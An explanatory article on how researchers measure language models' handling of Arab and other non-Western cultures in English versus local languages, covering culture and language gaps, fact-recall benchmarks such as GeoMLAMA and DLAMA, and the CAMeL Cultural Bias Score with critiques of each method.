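# How language models handle Arab and other non-Western cultures in English and in the local language

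## What is compared when a model is tested in two languages

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting words across an enormous collection of existing writing, called their pre-training data. Most of this data comes from Western sources, and the models do best in English, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. The review cites one study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Researchers have built tests for this kind of unevenness. The tests give models the names, places, dishes and customs of a non-Western culture, and some do so in both English and the local language.

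Makloube, an Arab dish, makes a good first example. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked a model to extract the food dish from a short Arabic text about a grandmother's cooking. The model missed it. In the slides for the paper, Naous and Xu print the Arabic for "her kitchen" beside the text, apparently as the model's answer. From the English version of the same text, the model extracted the makloube without trouble. When lasagna took makloube's place, the model found it in both languages. (The Arabic word for the dish is also the ordinary adjective "flipped", and the English spelling has no such second meaning.)

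### Four scores and two gaps

A result from one sentence could be due to chance, so a proper test runs many entities through the same set of sentences. An entity is a named thing tied to a culture, such as a person, a town, a dish or a football club. The test yields four scores: accuracy on Arab entities and on Western entities, each in Arabic and in English.

The **culture gap** is a model's accuracy on Western entities minus its accuracy on local ones, in the same language. A positive gap means the model does better on Western entities. The **language gap** is its accuracy in English minus its accuracy in the local language, on the same items about the local culture. For Arab entities, a positive language gap means the model does better in English than in Arabic.

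It's tempting to treat a smaller culture gap as good news for the local culture. Here are invented numbers, in percent, for a model where it isn't:

| | Text in Arabic | Text in English |
|---|---|---|
| Western entities | 85 | 72 |
| Arab entities | 75 | 70 |
| Culture gap | 10 | 2 |

Switching from Arabic to English cuts the culture gap from 10 points to 2, but only because accuracy falls more on Western entities than on Arab ones. The model gets 70 Arab entities right in English and 75 in Arabic, a language gap of −5. Arabic is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants the model to find Arab dishes and towns, even though the model looks more biased in Arabic.

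The arithmetic is general. Write $A$ and $W$ for accuracy on Arab and Western entities, with a subscript for the language. Then

$$(W_{ar}-A_{ar})-(W_{en}-A_{en})=(A_{en}-A_{ar})-(W_{en}-W_{ar})$$

The left side is how much the culture gap shrinks in English. The right side is the language gap minus the gain for Western entities from switching to English. In the table, this is −5 − (−13) = 8. The culture gap therefore narrows whenever English helps the Arab items more than the Western ones, or hurts them less, and the narrowing alone doesn't show which happened. This also occurs in real models. On men's names, the multilingual model Aya-23-35b had a marginally smaller culture gap in English than in Arabic, but its accuracy on the Arab names was more than six points lower in English.

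The same comparison works for factual questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, collected questions about local topics in 31 languages, had people translate the non-English ones into English, and compared the scores. Their "mother tongue effect" is accuracy in the local language minus accuracy in English, which is the language gap with its sign reversed. They also report the distance between each model's best and worst language, and warn that this distance can be small because the scores are all low. In their results, the model with the smallest distance, 8 points, answered about 2.5% of the questions correctly on average.

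### What "serving a culture" could mean

Someone who asks whether a model serves Arab users well may want to know whether it treats cultures equally within a language, for example whether it handles an Arab name in Arabic text as reliably as a Western one. The culture gap measures this. They may instead want to know how accurate the model is about Arab culture, regardless of how well it handles Western items. The score on Arab entities measures that, and the language gap shows whether the score is higher in English or Arabic.

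Neither number measures which culture the model assumes when the user hasn't named one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green, so the model had the local fact but hadn't used it in its first answer.

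In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built a whole test from questions like this, asking for the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, for example, without naming a country. They distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can answer, from its propensity, which is what it assumes. Because the American answer is sometimes also the local one (the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too), they measure propensity by taking the share of responses that contain the American answer and subtracting the share of cases in which that answer is locally correct. Across the 11 non-English languages they tested, which did not include Arabic, these shares averaged 50% and 26%.

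Naming the country in the prompt removes much of the gap in scores between English-speaking countries and the rest. In *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which scored open-ended advice against documented social norms from 75 countries, the gap fell from more than 20 points to under 10. A model's default culture isn't always American, though. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that Qwen-32B, a Chinese model, changed its answers least when the user came from China and most when the user came from the United States.

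The right default is also less clear than the right answer to a factual question. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, an earlier test entirely in Arabic, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out that Arabic speakers who live outside the Arab world might want a model to follow the culture around them. The makloube sentence doesn't raise this issue because it names the dish.

### Finding a name and knowing a fact

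The makloube test uses extractive question answering, in which the model reads a text and must copy out the entity that the text mentions. The test therefore requires no knowledge of Arab cooking. A model could do the task perfectly without being able to list one ingredient of makloube, and a model that can describe the dish at length could still overlook it in an Arabic sentence.

A question about a local radio station, with no text to consult, tests whether the model learned the fact in pre-training and can retrieve it in the language of the question. This kind of knowledge is different from recognition, so results on one don't settle anything about the other. Studies of the two could both be right even if they reached opposite answers about the best language to use.

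Recognition also depends on the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of one, before the model processes it. The same content can take many more tokens in one language than in another, and a tokeniser may split a script that was missing from its training data into single bytes. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows that when scores averaged a model's predictions over tokens, the model BLOOM appeared to be best at Russian, despite having little Russian in its training data, because its tokeniser split Russian into so many pieces. Measuring accuracy on matched items avoids this problem.

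After tokenisation, the two main types of model process text differently: generative models, the type behind chatbots, read from left to right and predict what comes next, while encoder models read the whole sentence at once. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that developers train an encoder by hiding a word in the middle of a text and making the model guess it from the words on both sides. Because of this difference, when Naous, Ryan and colleagues had models fill a blank in an Arabic sentence, they gave the encoders the full sentence and the generative models only the part before the blank. If the clue that the setting was Arab came after the blank, the generative models did not receive it, so the researchers rewrote some sentences to move the clue earlier.

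Naous and Xu tested generative models on extractive question answering. In the "Arabic" condition, the text was in Arabic, but the instruction stayed in English for all models except one. They tested encoders on named entity recognition (NER), which means marking the names in a text and labelling their type. For example, if a sentence says that Sheikh Bahaa received a delegation from a town, the model should mark "Bahaa" as a person and the town's name as a location.

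Plain accuracy suits a task with one right answer per text. It suits NER badly, because a model can go wrong both by missing names and by marking words that aren't names. Researchers use F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of marked names that are right) with recall (the share of real names that the model found):

$$F1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

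If a text contains 10 names and a model marks 8 words, 6 of them correctly, precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1 is about 67. An encoder needs extra training on labelled examples before it can do NER, and Naous and Xu had to use different examples for Arabic and for English. An F1 difference between the languages is therefore partly a difference between two training sets, which isn't a problem when comparing cultures within one language.

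### When the translated question is a different question

All these comparisons assume that the Arabic and English versions of an item are equivalent, which is sometimes plainly false. The drinking-age question most naturally concerns Indonesia when written in Indonesian but could concern dozens of countries when written in English, so even a perfect translation changes which answers are right. Naming the country fixes this, but other differences remain.

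Names need an English spelling. Naous and Xu found existing English versions of 88% of their entities on Wikidata and Wikipedia, and searched for the rest by hand. One Tunisian sports club could be spelled "Mzilla" or "Mdhilla", and they chose "Mdhilla" because Tunisians use it. A word with two senses may lose one of them in English, as makloube does. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) describes earlier work on items made of two sentences, where translating the sentences separately left them with fewer words in common than the English originals had. This gave models a false clue to the answer. *Language Unalignability* (2026) argues that some concepts may have no close counterpart in another language, though its measure of this depends on which model represents the words.

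Which version is the translation also matters. Naous and Xu started from posts that people had written in Arabic on X (formerly Twitter) and translated them into English, so any awkward wording from translation is in the English version. Benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, are more often written in English first, which puts any awkward wording in the other language. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared translations of one exam-style benchmark, MMLU, with tests that people had written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Scores on the Swedish translation helped to predict scores on Swedish entrance and licensing exams, even after accounting for model size and general skill in Swedish. They did not significantly improve predictions for questions about Swedish people and events. The local content may explain this, but those questions also required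 free answers instead of multiple choice, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

Writing new questions in each language avoids translation, but the questions no longer match across languages. *Apples to Apples?* notes that equal scores on two locally written exams don't mean equal performance, since nobody has made the exams equally hard. Careful translation is probably the less bad option for measuring a language gap. Even with careful translation, *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cautions that a gap can reflect weak cultural competence, properties of the language itself, or an inseparable mixture of the two.

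### Who counts as Arab or Western

For the rows of the table, Naous and Xu define the Arab countries as the members of the League of Arab States and "Western" as Europe and North America. Two students, both native Arabic speakers, sorted the entities from Wikipedia into Arab, Western, other cultures and not culture-specific. They agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The culture gap uses only the Arab and Western groups, so it excludes Turkish, Iranian and Japanese dishes and, on a literal reading of "Western", Australian ones.

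Arab League membership is political and only loosely matches language. The Comoros is a member, but its place names come from Comorian, which is in the same broad language family as Swahili, not Arabic. Religion is also a rough way to separate Arab from Western culture. In the earlier Arabic-only test, Naous, Ryan and colleagues listed mosques as Arab and churches as Western because Islam and Christianity are the dominant religions on each side. That is defensible as shorthand, but it can't sensibly classify a Coptic church in Cairo or a mosque in Sarajevo.

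The Western group in that earlier test was also lopsided, with about 9,500 North American places and 1,500 European ones. Its "accuracy on Western places" was therefore mostly accuracy on North American places.

Naous, Ryan and colleagues left finer divisions, by country or region, to later work. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object that even national borders are too coarse a proxy for culture, because they miss differences within a country. The Arab group pools more than twenty countries, so its single score could average a high score for Moroccan dishes and a low one for Yemeni dishes, and the four-cell table would not show the difference.

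## Early fact-recall tests, 2022 and 2023

Unlike the makloube sentence, which tests whether a model can find a name, two older studies tested what models know. Their models, mostly small systems from 2018 to 2021, have long been replaced, so the scores are no guide to today's chatbots. The studies still show how much conclusions about English depend on which facts researchers ask about and how they score the answers.

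### Twenty-five questions about each country

*GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a country's own language is the best one for drawing out what a model knows about that country. It covers 16 everyday topics on which countries differ, such as wedding dress, staple foods and traffic rules. The researchers wrote sentences with a blank, for example about the usual colour of the dress at a traditional Chinese wedding. They made versions for the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, each in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. People familiar with each country supplied the right answers. The researchers avoided festival names and other region-specific terms, so the answers are ordinary words like "red" and "rice" instead of entities.

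The test's 3,125 prompts cover only 25 distinct questions per country, because every question comes in five languages and five wordings.

The model picks from a list of about five candidates on average, which mixes the right answers for all five countries with some wrong ones. For each candidate $e$, the researchers took the average log-probability per token that the model gave it with the country named, $l_e$, and subtracted the same quantity with the country left out, $l'_e$:

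$$s_e=l_e-l'_e$$

The model's answer is the candidate with the highest $s_e$, or the top two candidates if the question has two right answers. The subtraction is meant to stop a model from choosing "knives" over "chopsticks" for China merely because "knives" is the more common word.

Yin and colleagues tested 11 models and recorded which language gave each model its best score for each country. Iran was the only country whose own language, Persian, gave the most models their best score. English did so for China and India, and Persian did for the United States. Chinese and Persian tied for Kenya, with three models each.

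Counting winners hides how large the differences were. Averaging the 11 models' scores gives a more mixed picture:

| Questions about | Asked in English (%) | Asked in the country's own language (%) | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36.4 | 31.9 | +4.5 |
| India | 40.8 | 33.4 | +7.4 |
| Iran | 25.7 | 34.7 | −9.0 |
| Kenya | 28.8 | 32.2 | −3.4 |

The models scored higher in English than in the local language for two countries and lower for the other two. For Kenya, Hindi had the highest average, ahead of Swahili, and English had the lowest. All of these scores are low. Random guessing would get roughly a quarter of the answers right, so the English score for Iran shows almost no knowledge of the country. Each country has only about 30 right answers in total, so the gap for Kenya amounts to about one answer.

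The oddest result is that the models scored higher on the United States in Persian, averaging 50%, than in English, where they averaged 30%. The subtraction may partly explain this. If a model has learned from English text that wedding dresses are white, it gives "white" a high probability before the prompt names any country. Adding "American" barely raises that probability, so the right answer gets a poor score. The same could happen with Chinese customs in Chinese. Three of the 11 models, the mT5 family, matched the American answers 43% of the time in English with no country named, but only 24% when the prompt named the United States. Their English scores for the other four countries fell too, which suggests a more general problem with the scoring.

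Yin and colleagues also used the prompts that named no country to see which culture the models assumed. Most models matched India's answers most often, and the researchers concluded that the models had no built-in leaning towards the United States. But India has more right answers per question than the other countries, so its answers are the easiest to match by chance.

### Do people leave out the obvious?

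To explain why local languages did so poorly, Yin and colleagues pointed to reporting bias, the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme had found "murdered" about four times as often as "breathed" in roughly a trillion words of web text. Writers skip what their readers already know, so on this account someone in India has no reason to mention which side of the car the driver sits on, while a foreign visitor might.

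If that is the explanation, text in the local language should state local customs less often, relative to its size, than foreign text does. This should hold for every country, but mainly for things that locals take for granted, since they have plenty of reasons to write about their own festivals and football clubs.

Yin and colleagues checked the first of these predictions on only one topic. In English Wikipedia, "China", "rice" and "staple food" occurred together 25 times, and the Chinese equivalents occurred together 3 times in Chinese Wikipedia. English Wikipedia had 7.6 times as many sentences, so the rates were almost the same, about 0.34 and 0.32 per million sentences. One more Chinese example would have made the Chinese rate higher. The results for American bread fit the theory better, with a rate about three times higher in Chinese than in English, but they also rest on three Chinese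 examples. The researchers did not test whether such counts predict a model's answers.

Their results for Iran go against the second prediction, because Persian was the best language there by a clear margin. A fact that is rare in text also isn't necessarily missing from a model. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models gave more realistic estimates than raw text counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating. The models did worse on thinking and breathing, and exaggerated rare events.

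The third prediction has more support. *Multilinguals and Wikipedia Editing* (2013) describes earlier work that found most language editions of Wikipedia give extra prominence to places, people and events from where the language is spoken, though it reported no results for Arabic or Persian. *Mining cross-cultural relations from Wikipedia* (2014) found a similar pattern across 31 European food cultures, with Bulgarian and Hungarian contributors among the most interested in their own cuisines. Results about obvious customs therefore shouldn't be extended to dishes and towns. These findings are still consistent with reporting bias, because an article about a Hungarian dish tells readers something they may not know.

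*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) supports that distinction. It tested models on Arab, Chinese and Japanese culture, with native speakers rating the answers. The models did better in the native language than in English, but the gap was smaller for everyday commonsense. Guo and colleagues suggest that foreigners state such knowledge explicitly more often than locals do, and report that an analysis using search engines supported this. Reporting bias therefore probably exists, but in their data it reduced the native language's lead without reversing it. This effect also depends on outsiders noticing a difference. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested whether image captions from other languages could supply what English captions leave out. They didn't help, apparently because speakers of every language leave out the same things.

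Weak skill in the local language is a simpler explanation for much of the English advantage. Yin and colleagues also gave their questions to GPT-3, an early large model, which wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list. In English, it got between 55% and 66% right for the four non-Western countries. In Swahili, it got nothing right about any country, including the United States. Kenyans' reticence about their own country cannot explain the failure on questions about other countries.

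Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to GPT-4 in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*. This time the model scored higher in Chinese than in English for China (89% to 85%), and higher in Persian than in English for Iran (51% to 44%). It still scored higher in English for India and Kenya. The scoring was different, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, but if Chinese results were worse in 2022 because Chinese writers leave obvious facts unstated, it's hard to see why that wouldn't matter in 2024 too. Later researchers have tried to adjust for language skill directly.

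### Why Western facts favoured English

The other early test used encyclopedic facts, such as capitals and birthplaces. It grew out of a benchmark called LAMA, which stores each fact as a triple (Paris, capital of, France) and uses a template to turn it into a sentence with a blank. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, translated the benchmark into 53 languages and tested mBERT, an encoder trained on 104 language editions of Wikipedia. In 32 of the languages, mBERT scored less than 60% of its English score on the same facts, which appears to strongly favor asking in English.

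Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, objected to LAMA's choice of facts. LAMA drew most of them from a collection that matched entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to the opening summaries of English Wikipedia articles, so facts missing from those summaries were unlikely to be included. Across 26 relations involving people or places, 63.6% of LAMA's facts concerned 21 Western countries. For birthplaces, the share was 77%. English text probably covers such facts much better than Arabic text does, so the test favoured English even before translation.

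The choice of facts can also favour Arabic. On the benchmark's questions about people's religion, mBERT scored 23% in Arabic and 1.5% in English. Islam was the right answer to more than half of the English items, so a model that tends to guess "Islam" in Arabic would do well without knowing anything about the person. The English wording widened the gap by inviting adjectives such as "Christian", which the scoring treated as errors because the answer key usually had "Christianity".

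### A balanced set of Arab and Western facts

Keleg and Magdy built their replacement directly from Wikidata. For 20 relations, they queried facts about people and places from the 22 Arab League countries and from 21 Western countries (including Australia but not Scandinavia or eastern Europe). They ranked the facts by the length of the subject's Wikipedia article, reasoning that editors take more care over long articles, and kept up to 1,000 per relation for each group. They then collected every valid answer, so that both Africa and Asia count as correct for Egypt, and dropped any fact that lacked a label in Arabic or English. This left 10,946 Arab facts and 13,589 Western ones.

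They tested mBERT in both languages, the Arabic-only model arBERT in Arabic and the original English-only BERT in English. Each model ranked all the possible answers for a relation, and the score is the percentage of facts for which a right answer came first:

| Model and prompt language | Arab facts | Western facts | Culture gap | Whole balanced set | Older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, Arabic | 13.7 | 15.1 | +1.4 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
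| arBERT, Arabic | 33.6 | 23.0 | −10.6 | 27.7 | 24.4 |
| mBERT, English | 21.2 | 37.7 | +16.5 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| BERT, English | 27.5 | 31.3 | +3.8 | 29.6 | 37.9 |

On the older benchmark, English BERT leads arBERT by 13.5 points. On the balanced set the lead is 1.9 points, and on Arab facts alone BERT is 6.1 points behind. Since BERT leads by 8.3 points on Western facts, its overall lead on a test with a Western share of $w$ would be

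$$8.3w-6.1(1-w)$$

This is zero when $w$ is about 42%, so anyone assembling a test from these facts could make either model win by changing the mix.

The mix can't fully explain BERT's 13.5-point lead. With LAMA's Western share of 63.6%, the formula gives a lead of only about 3 points, and even an all-Western test would give only 8.3. Something else about the older facts must have favoured English, possibly their origin in English Wikipedia summaries. Only 40% of the balanced set's Western facts, and 18% of its Arab facts, appear in the collection that LAMA used. The balanced set also accepts more answers and covers fewer relations.

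mBERT, the only model tested in both languages, scored 7.5 points higher on Arab facts in English than in Arabic, even with the facts balanced. The gap between its scores on the two cultures was much smaller in Arabic than in English, but only because it scored so low on both in Arabic. English was therefore the better language for asking mBERT about Arab facts, but anyone who could use arBERT would have done better asking in Arabic.

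Some of arBERT's success on Arab facts may come from guessing. When asked for the original language of a film or other work, it answered "Arabic" for 31% of the Western works, and BERT answered "English" for 45% of the Arab ones. Kassner and colleagues had found the same pattern in mBERT, which tended to name Italy as a country of origin when the prompt was in Italian. Such guessing can distort newer tests too. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 correctly identified Kenya as the country described in a sentence more often in Swahili (48%) than in English (34%), yet did much worse in Swahili on the GeoMLAMA questions about Kenya. Guessing can't account for all of arBERT's lead, though, because it got 95% of Arab capitals right, against 36% for BERT, and each country has a different capital.

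The templates are another weakness, because Keleg and Magdy kept the older benchmark's machine translations to make the comparison fair. The Arabic sentence about musical instruments uses the verb for playing a game. BERT named the right instrument for 28% of the Western musicians and arBERT for 0.2%, and this relation accounts for about 2 of BERT's 8.3 points on Western facts. Kassner and colleagues had found that correcting templates by hand made little difference in German, Hindi and Japanese, but they didn't test corrected templates in Arabic.

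Keleg and Magdy also ran a small pilot with GPT-3.5 on seven relations. On the Arab facts, the model did better in English on three relations, better in Arabic on three, and equally well in both on one. Most of these relations had only 22 Arab facts.

Both studies compared finished models, so they could only infer which features of the training text caused the differences. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) changed the training text, removing every mention of certain subjects from the Persian part and then testing the model on them in Persian. The model scored close to the minimum on subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in English, and about 46% to 51% on those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Scores were 24 points higher when the Persian mentions were left in. A model can therefore use what it learned in English about famous subjects when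 answering in the local language, but for a person or town that English text barely mentions, local text may be the only source. Keleg and Magdy's method tends to exclude such subjects because it favours long Wikipedia articles and requires labels in both languages. Even their balanced set may therefore make English look better than it would on facts well known only locally.

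## The Arabic-only test that found a preference for Western names and foods

CAMeL, the dataset that Naous and colleagues built for *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tests which names, dishes and drinks a model assigns high probability in an Arabic sentence, whereas the fact-recall tests measured what models knew about Arab countries. They posted the paper in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. All 16 models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe today's chatbots. However, later bilingual and Asian tests build on the method.

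The title refers to a trial that Naous and colleagues describe in their slides. They asked GPT-4 and JAIS, an Arabic-English model, to finish an Arabic sentence about going for a drink with friends after the sunset prayer. The models' suggestions included coffee and hibiscus, but also wine, whisky and tequila. A few odd completions prove little, so the researchers built a test large enough to give a score.

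### The entities and the sentences

The dataset has 20,368 entities of eight types: personal names, food, drinks, clothing, locations, authors, football clubs and places of worship. Most came from Wikidata. Wikidata supplied only 87 Arab dishes, so the researchers also searched a large crawl of Arabic web pages for phrases such as "recipe of" and "the meal", took the word that came next, and sorted the results by hand. This brought the number of Arab dishes to 326. Locations make up 61% of the list, but they don't dominate the main score. That score uses random samples of 50 Arab and 50 Western entities per type and averages over the types.

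The researchers took the 628 sentences from Twitter posts and replaced the entity each user had mentioned with a blank. In 250 of the sentences, only an Arab entity fits. In one, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and says what they made today. The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint about a terrible meal, and either an Arab or a Western entity fits. More than two thirds of the 250 Arab sentences are in dialect rather than formal written Arabic.

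### How the Cultural Bias Score works

For each blank, the researchers compared the probability that a model gave to every Arab entity with the probability that it gave to every Western one. The **Cultural Bias Score** (CBS) is the percentage of these comparisons that the Western entity wins. With $N$ Arab entities $a_i$, $M$ Western entities $b_j$ and $K$ sentences $t_k$, it is

$$\text{CBS}=\frac{100}{K N M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[P(b_j\mid t_k)>P(a_i\mid t_k)\right]$$

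The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Take one sentence about the dinner that an Arab grandmother always makes, with two Arab dishes and three Western ones. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Lasagna (1.0%) | Ravioli (0.5%) | Pudding (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabsa (2.0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majboos (0.4%) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Western dish wins two of the six comparisons, so the CBS is 33%. An ideal model would score close to 0% on a sentence like this, and one that drew no distinction between the two cultures would score about 50%.

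The CBS depends on how the whole lists rank against each other, including rare dishes that a model would almost never write, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of what a model writes is Western. In the example, if majboos became less likely than pudding, the CBS would rise to 50%, but kabsa would still be the most likely of the five dishes.

A later experiment looked at free writing instead. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the 378 neutral sentences to GPT-4o and asked GPT-5 to judge the responses. GPT-5 found no cultural leaning in 327 of them, a Middle Eastern one in 33 and a Western one in 17. A CBS of 50% or 60% suggests a much stronger Western preference than this, although GPT-4o is newer than the models in the original test and the result depends on the judge. A second judge, GLM4, found a leaning in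 only 4 responses, but it also found very little bias in anything else Tan and colleagues showed it.

### Scores near 50%, with or without an Arab setting

Most models in the original test scored between 40% and 60% on the sentences that only an Arab entity fits. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Women's names | Food | Locations | All types, Arab context | All types, neutral context |
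|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBERT (Arabic-only encoder) | 34.7 | 38.0 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| AraGPT2-large (Arabic-only, generative) | 49.4 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 45.5 | 46.1 |
| XLM-R-large (multilingual encoder) | 38.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| JAIS (Arabic-English, generative) | 45.9 | 54.3 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| BLOOM (multilingual, generative) | 62.2 | 58.6 | 66.0 | 63.5 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (multilingual, generative) | 68.7 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 62.5 | 60.9 |

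Naous and colleagues conclude that models prefer Western entities even in Arab contexts. "Prefer" is accurate for BLOOM and GPT-3.5 but too strong for many of the other models, which scored around 50%, about what random choice would give. ARBERT assigned the Arab name a higher probability in about two thirds of the comparisons between women's names.

The last two columns are better evidence of a problem. Telling a model that the cook, the city or the friend is Arab should push the score towards zero, but the score barely moved. The Arab context lowered the average in all 14 encoder versions tested, by about 3 points at most. In BLOOM and GPT-3.5, the average was slightly higher with the Arab context than without it. So the models mostly failed to use the cue, whether or not they favored Western options without it.

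Training only on Arabic didn't eliminate the preference for Western names and foods. The Arabic-only models generally scored lower than the multilingual ones, and all nine Arabic-only encoder versions scored below 50% on food, but none scored close to zero. CAMeLBERT, an Arabic-only encoder that shares the dataset's name by coincidence, averaged 57% and reached 76% on men's names. The researchers suggest that Arabic text itself often covers Western topics.

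The researchers also compared the lists of numbers each encoder uses to represent the entities. In most Arabic-only encoders, Arab and Western entities formed visibly separate groups, while in XLM-R and mBERT they were mixed. ARBERT separated them but still scored 46%. A model can evidently represent the difference between the two groups without using it to fill in a blank.

### Problems with the score

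Some of the results are hard to take at face value. On places of worship, XLM-R-large gave the church's name a higher probability than the mosque's in 84% of comparisons, in sentences about topics such as Ramadan prayers and Quran recitation. I doubt that any amount of Western text would make a model associate Ramadan prayers with churches. Some property of the names themselves probably decided many of these comparisons.

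One possible explanation is how the score handles long names. When the tokeniser split an entity into several pieces, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over the pieces. Suppose a generative model gives the first piece of a long Western name a probability of 0.1% and each of the other three pieces 90%, because the beginning makes the rest easy to predict. The average is about 68%, although the probability of the whole name is only about 0.07%. An Arab name that is a single token with a probability of 1% is about fourteen times as likely, but it scores lower. If Western names in Arabic script break into more pieces than Arab names do, the CBS will be too high. This can't fully explain the result, since mT5, whose vocabulary has only about 7,500 Arabic pieces, averaged 49%.

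Another difficulty affects only the generative models, which received just the text before the blank. Arabic adjectives follow their nouns, so in a phrase like "the Arab [drink]" the word for "Arab" comes after the blank. In four of the ten sample sentences the paper prints from the Arab-context set, the cue comes too late for a generative model to use it. The researchers rewrote such sentences, which removes the worst of the problem if they caught every case, but it also means that encoders and generative models were tested on slightly different sentences. The generative models still lacked any other helpful context that came later in the sentence. This may explain part of the gap between BLOOM or GPT-3.5 and the encoders, though JAIS and AraGPT2-large had the same disadvantage and scored about 51% and 46%.

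Naous and Xu later added that the original sentences were short and named the type of entity too explicitly to suit generative models on tasks such as extractive question answering. GPT-4 has no CBS because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate it.

### More mistakes on Arab entities

The other experiments don't depend on the CBS. To test named entity recognition, Naous and colleagues put Arab and then Western entities into the same Arabic sentences and checked whether models marked them correctly. The models did better on the Western ones, by up to 20 F1 points on locations and about 5 on personal names. The sentences describe an Arab city or an Arab friend, so Western names don't fit, and using the context should have helped models recognize the Arab ones. The generative models, which saw five worked examples before each sentence, also had their clearest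 gap on locations.

Sentiment analysis means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Two native speakers had labelled the sentences, and the researchers again swapped only the entity. A **false negative** here is a sentence that a model called negative but the native speakers did not, such as praise for a restaurant's makloube classed as a complaint. Models made more of these mistakes when the sentence contained an Arab entity. False positives, sentences wrongly called positive, showed no consistent difference between the cultures.

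Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, the entity must have caused the extra false negatives. The models may have learned negative associations with Arab food or clubs, but there are other possible explanations. An Arab entity whose name is also an ordinary word could change how a model interprets the sentence. The models had also learned the task from Arabic hotel reviews, which are quite unlike posts about football or dinner. But the harm to a company that uses such a model to sort customer comments is the same whatever the cause.

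The researchers also had JAIS-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write Arabic stories about characters with each name in the dataset. For each adjective, they calculated an odds ratio by dividing its odds of appearing in stories about Western-named characters by its odds in stories about Arab-named ones. In the slides, Naous and colleagues give ratios of 0.34 and 0.47 for "poor" in two of the models, so its odds were two to three times as high in the Arab stories. Words for wealth, popularity and likeability were more typical of the Western stories. The analysis covered only adjectives, and some names may have led the models to write stories with a historical setting. One of the poor characters was called al-Aas, a name better known from early Islamic history than from modern life.

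### Which Arabic text leans West

To look for a source of the bias, Naous and colleagues compared six collections of Arabic text that developers use for pre-training. They trained a separate 4-gram model on each. A 4-gram model is a simple language model that predicts each word from the three before it, using counts of how often each four-word sequence occurs in the text. Its preferences come directly from those counts, so the researchers could compute a CBS for each collection.

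Arabic Wikipedia had the highest score, followed by international news and web pages, while local Arab news and tweets had the lowest. The researchers explain that many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects and that much of the web is machine-translated, often from English. They also found a small sign of translated text in the larger models. Arabic speakers usually drop the pronoun "I" because the verb already expresses it, and removing it from the neutral sentences lowered BLOOM's score by about 4 points. But the change was under 2 points in almost every other model, and mT5's score rose by 2.6.

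A 4-gram model uses so few words of context that it often leaves out the Arab cue. It mainly measures which entities tend to follow common phrases such as "in the city of". The formula also counts a tie as a comparison that the Western entity didn't win. The researchers used no smoothing (a correction that gives unseen sequences a small probability), so two entities that never follow a phrase can tie at zero. A collection that lacks many of the entities could therefore get a low score even if it contains little about Arab culture.

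The ranking of the collections also doesn't predict the ranking of the models. mBERT learned only from Wikipedia, the most Western-leaning source, yet had the lowest average of the multilingual encoders, at 49%. MARBERT learned only from tweets, one of the least Western-leaning sources, and also averaged 49%, while its sister model ARBERT learned from formal Arabic and averaged 46%. These models differ in other ways, but if the choice of text mattered as much as the 4-gram results suggest, the order should probably have been reversed. Adding more local news and tweets to the training data is a reasonable idea, but this evidence doesn't really test it.

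### A few Arab examples before the sentence

Changing the prompt is much easier than changing the training data. The researchers tried putting an "[Arab]" marker before each sentence, which had little effect. Putting a few randomly chosen Arab entities there instead lowered the CBS of most models. These examples never included the entity under test, so the models couldn't improve their scores by repeating it.

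The improvement suggests that the models had some knowledge of which entities belong together but didn't use it when given only the sentence. The effect may also be shallower, since a list of Arab names makes any similar-looking name more likely. Which explanation is right hardly matters to someone who wants Arab names in the output.

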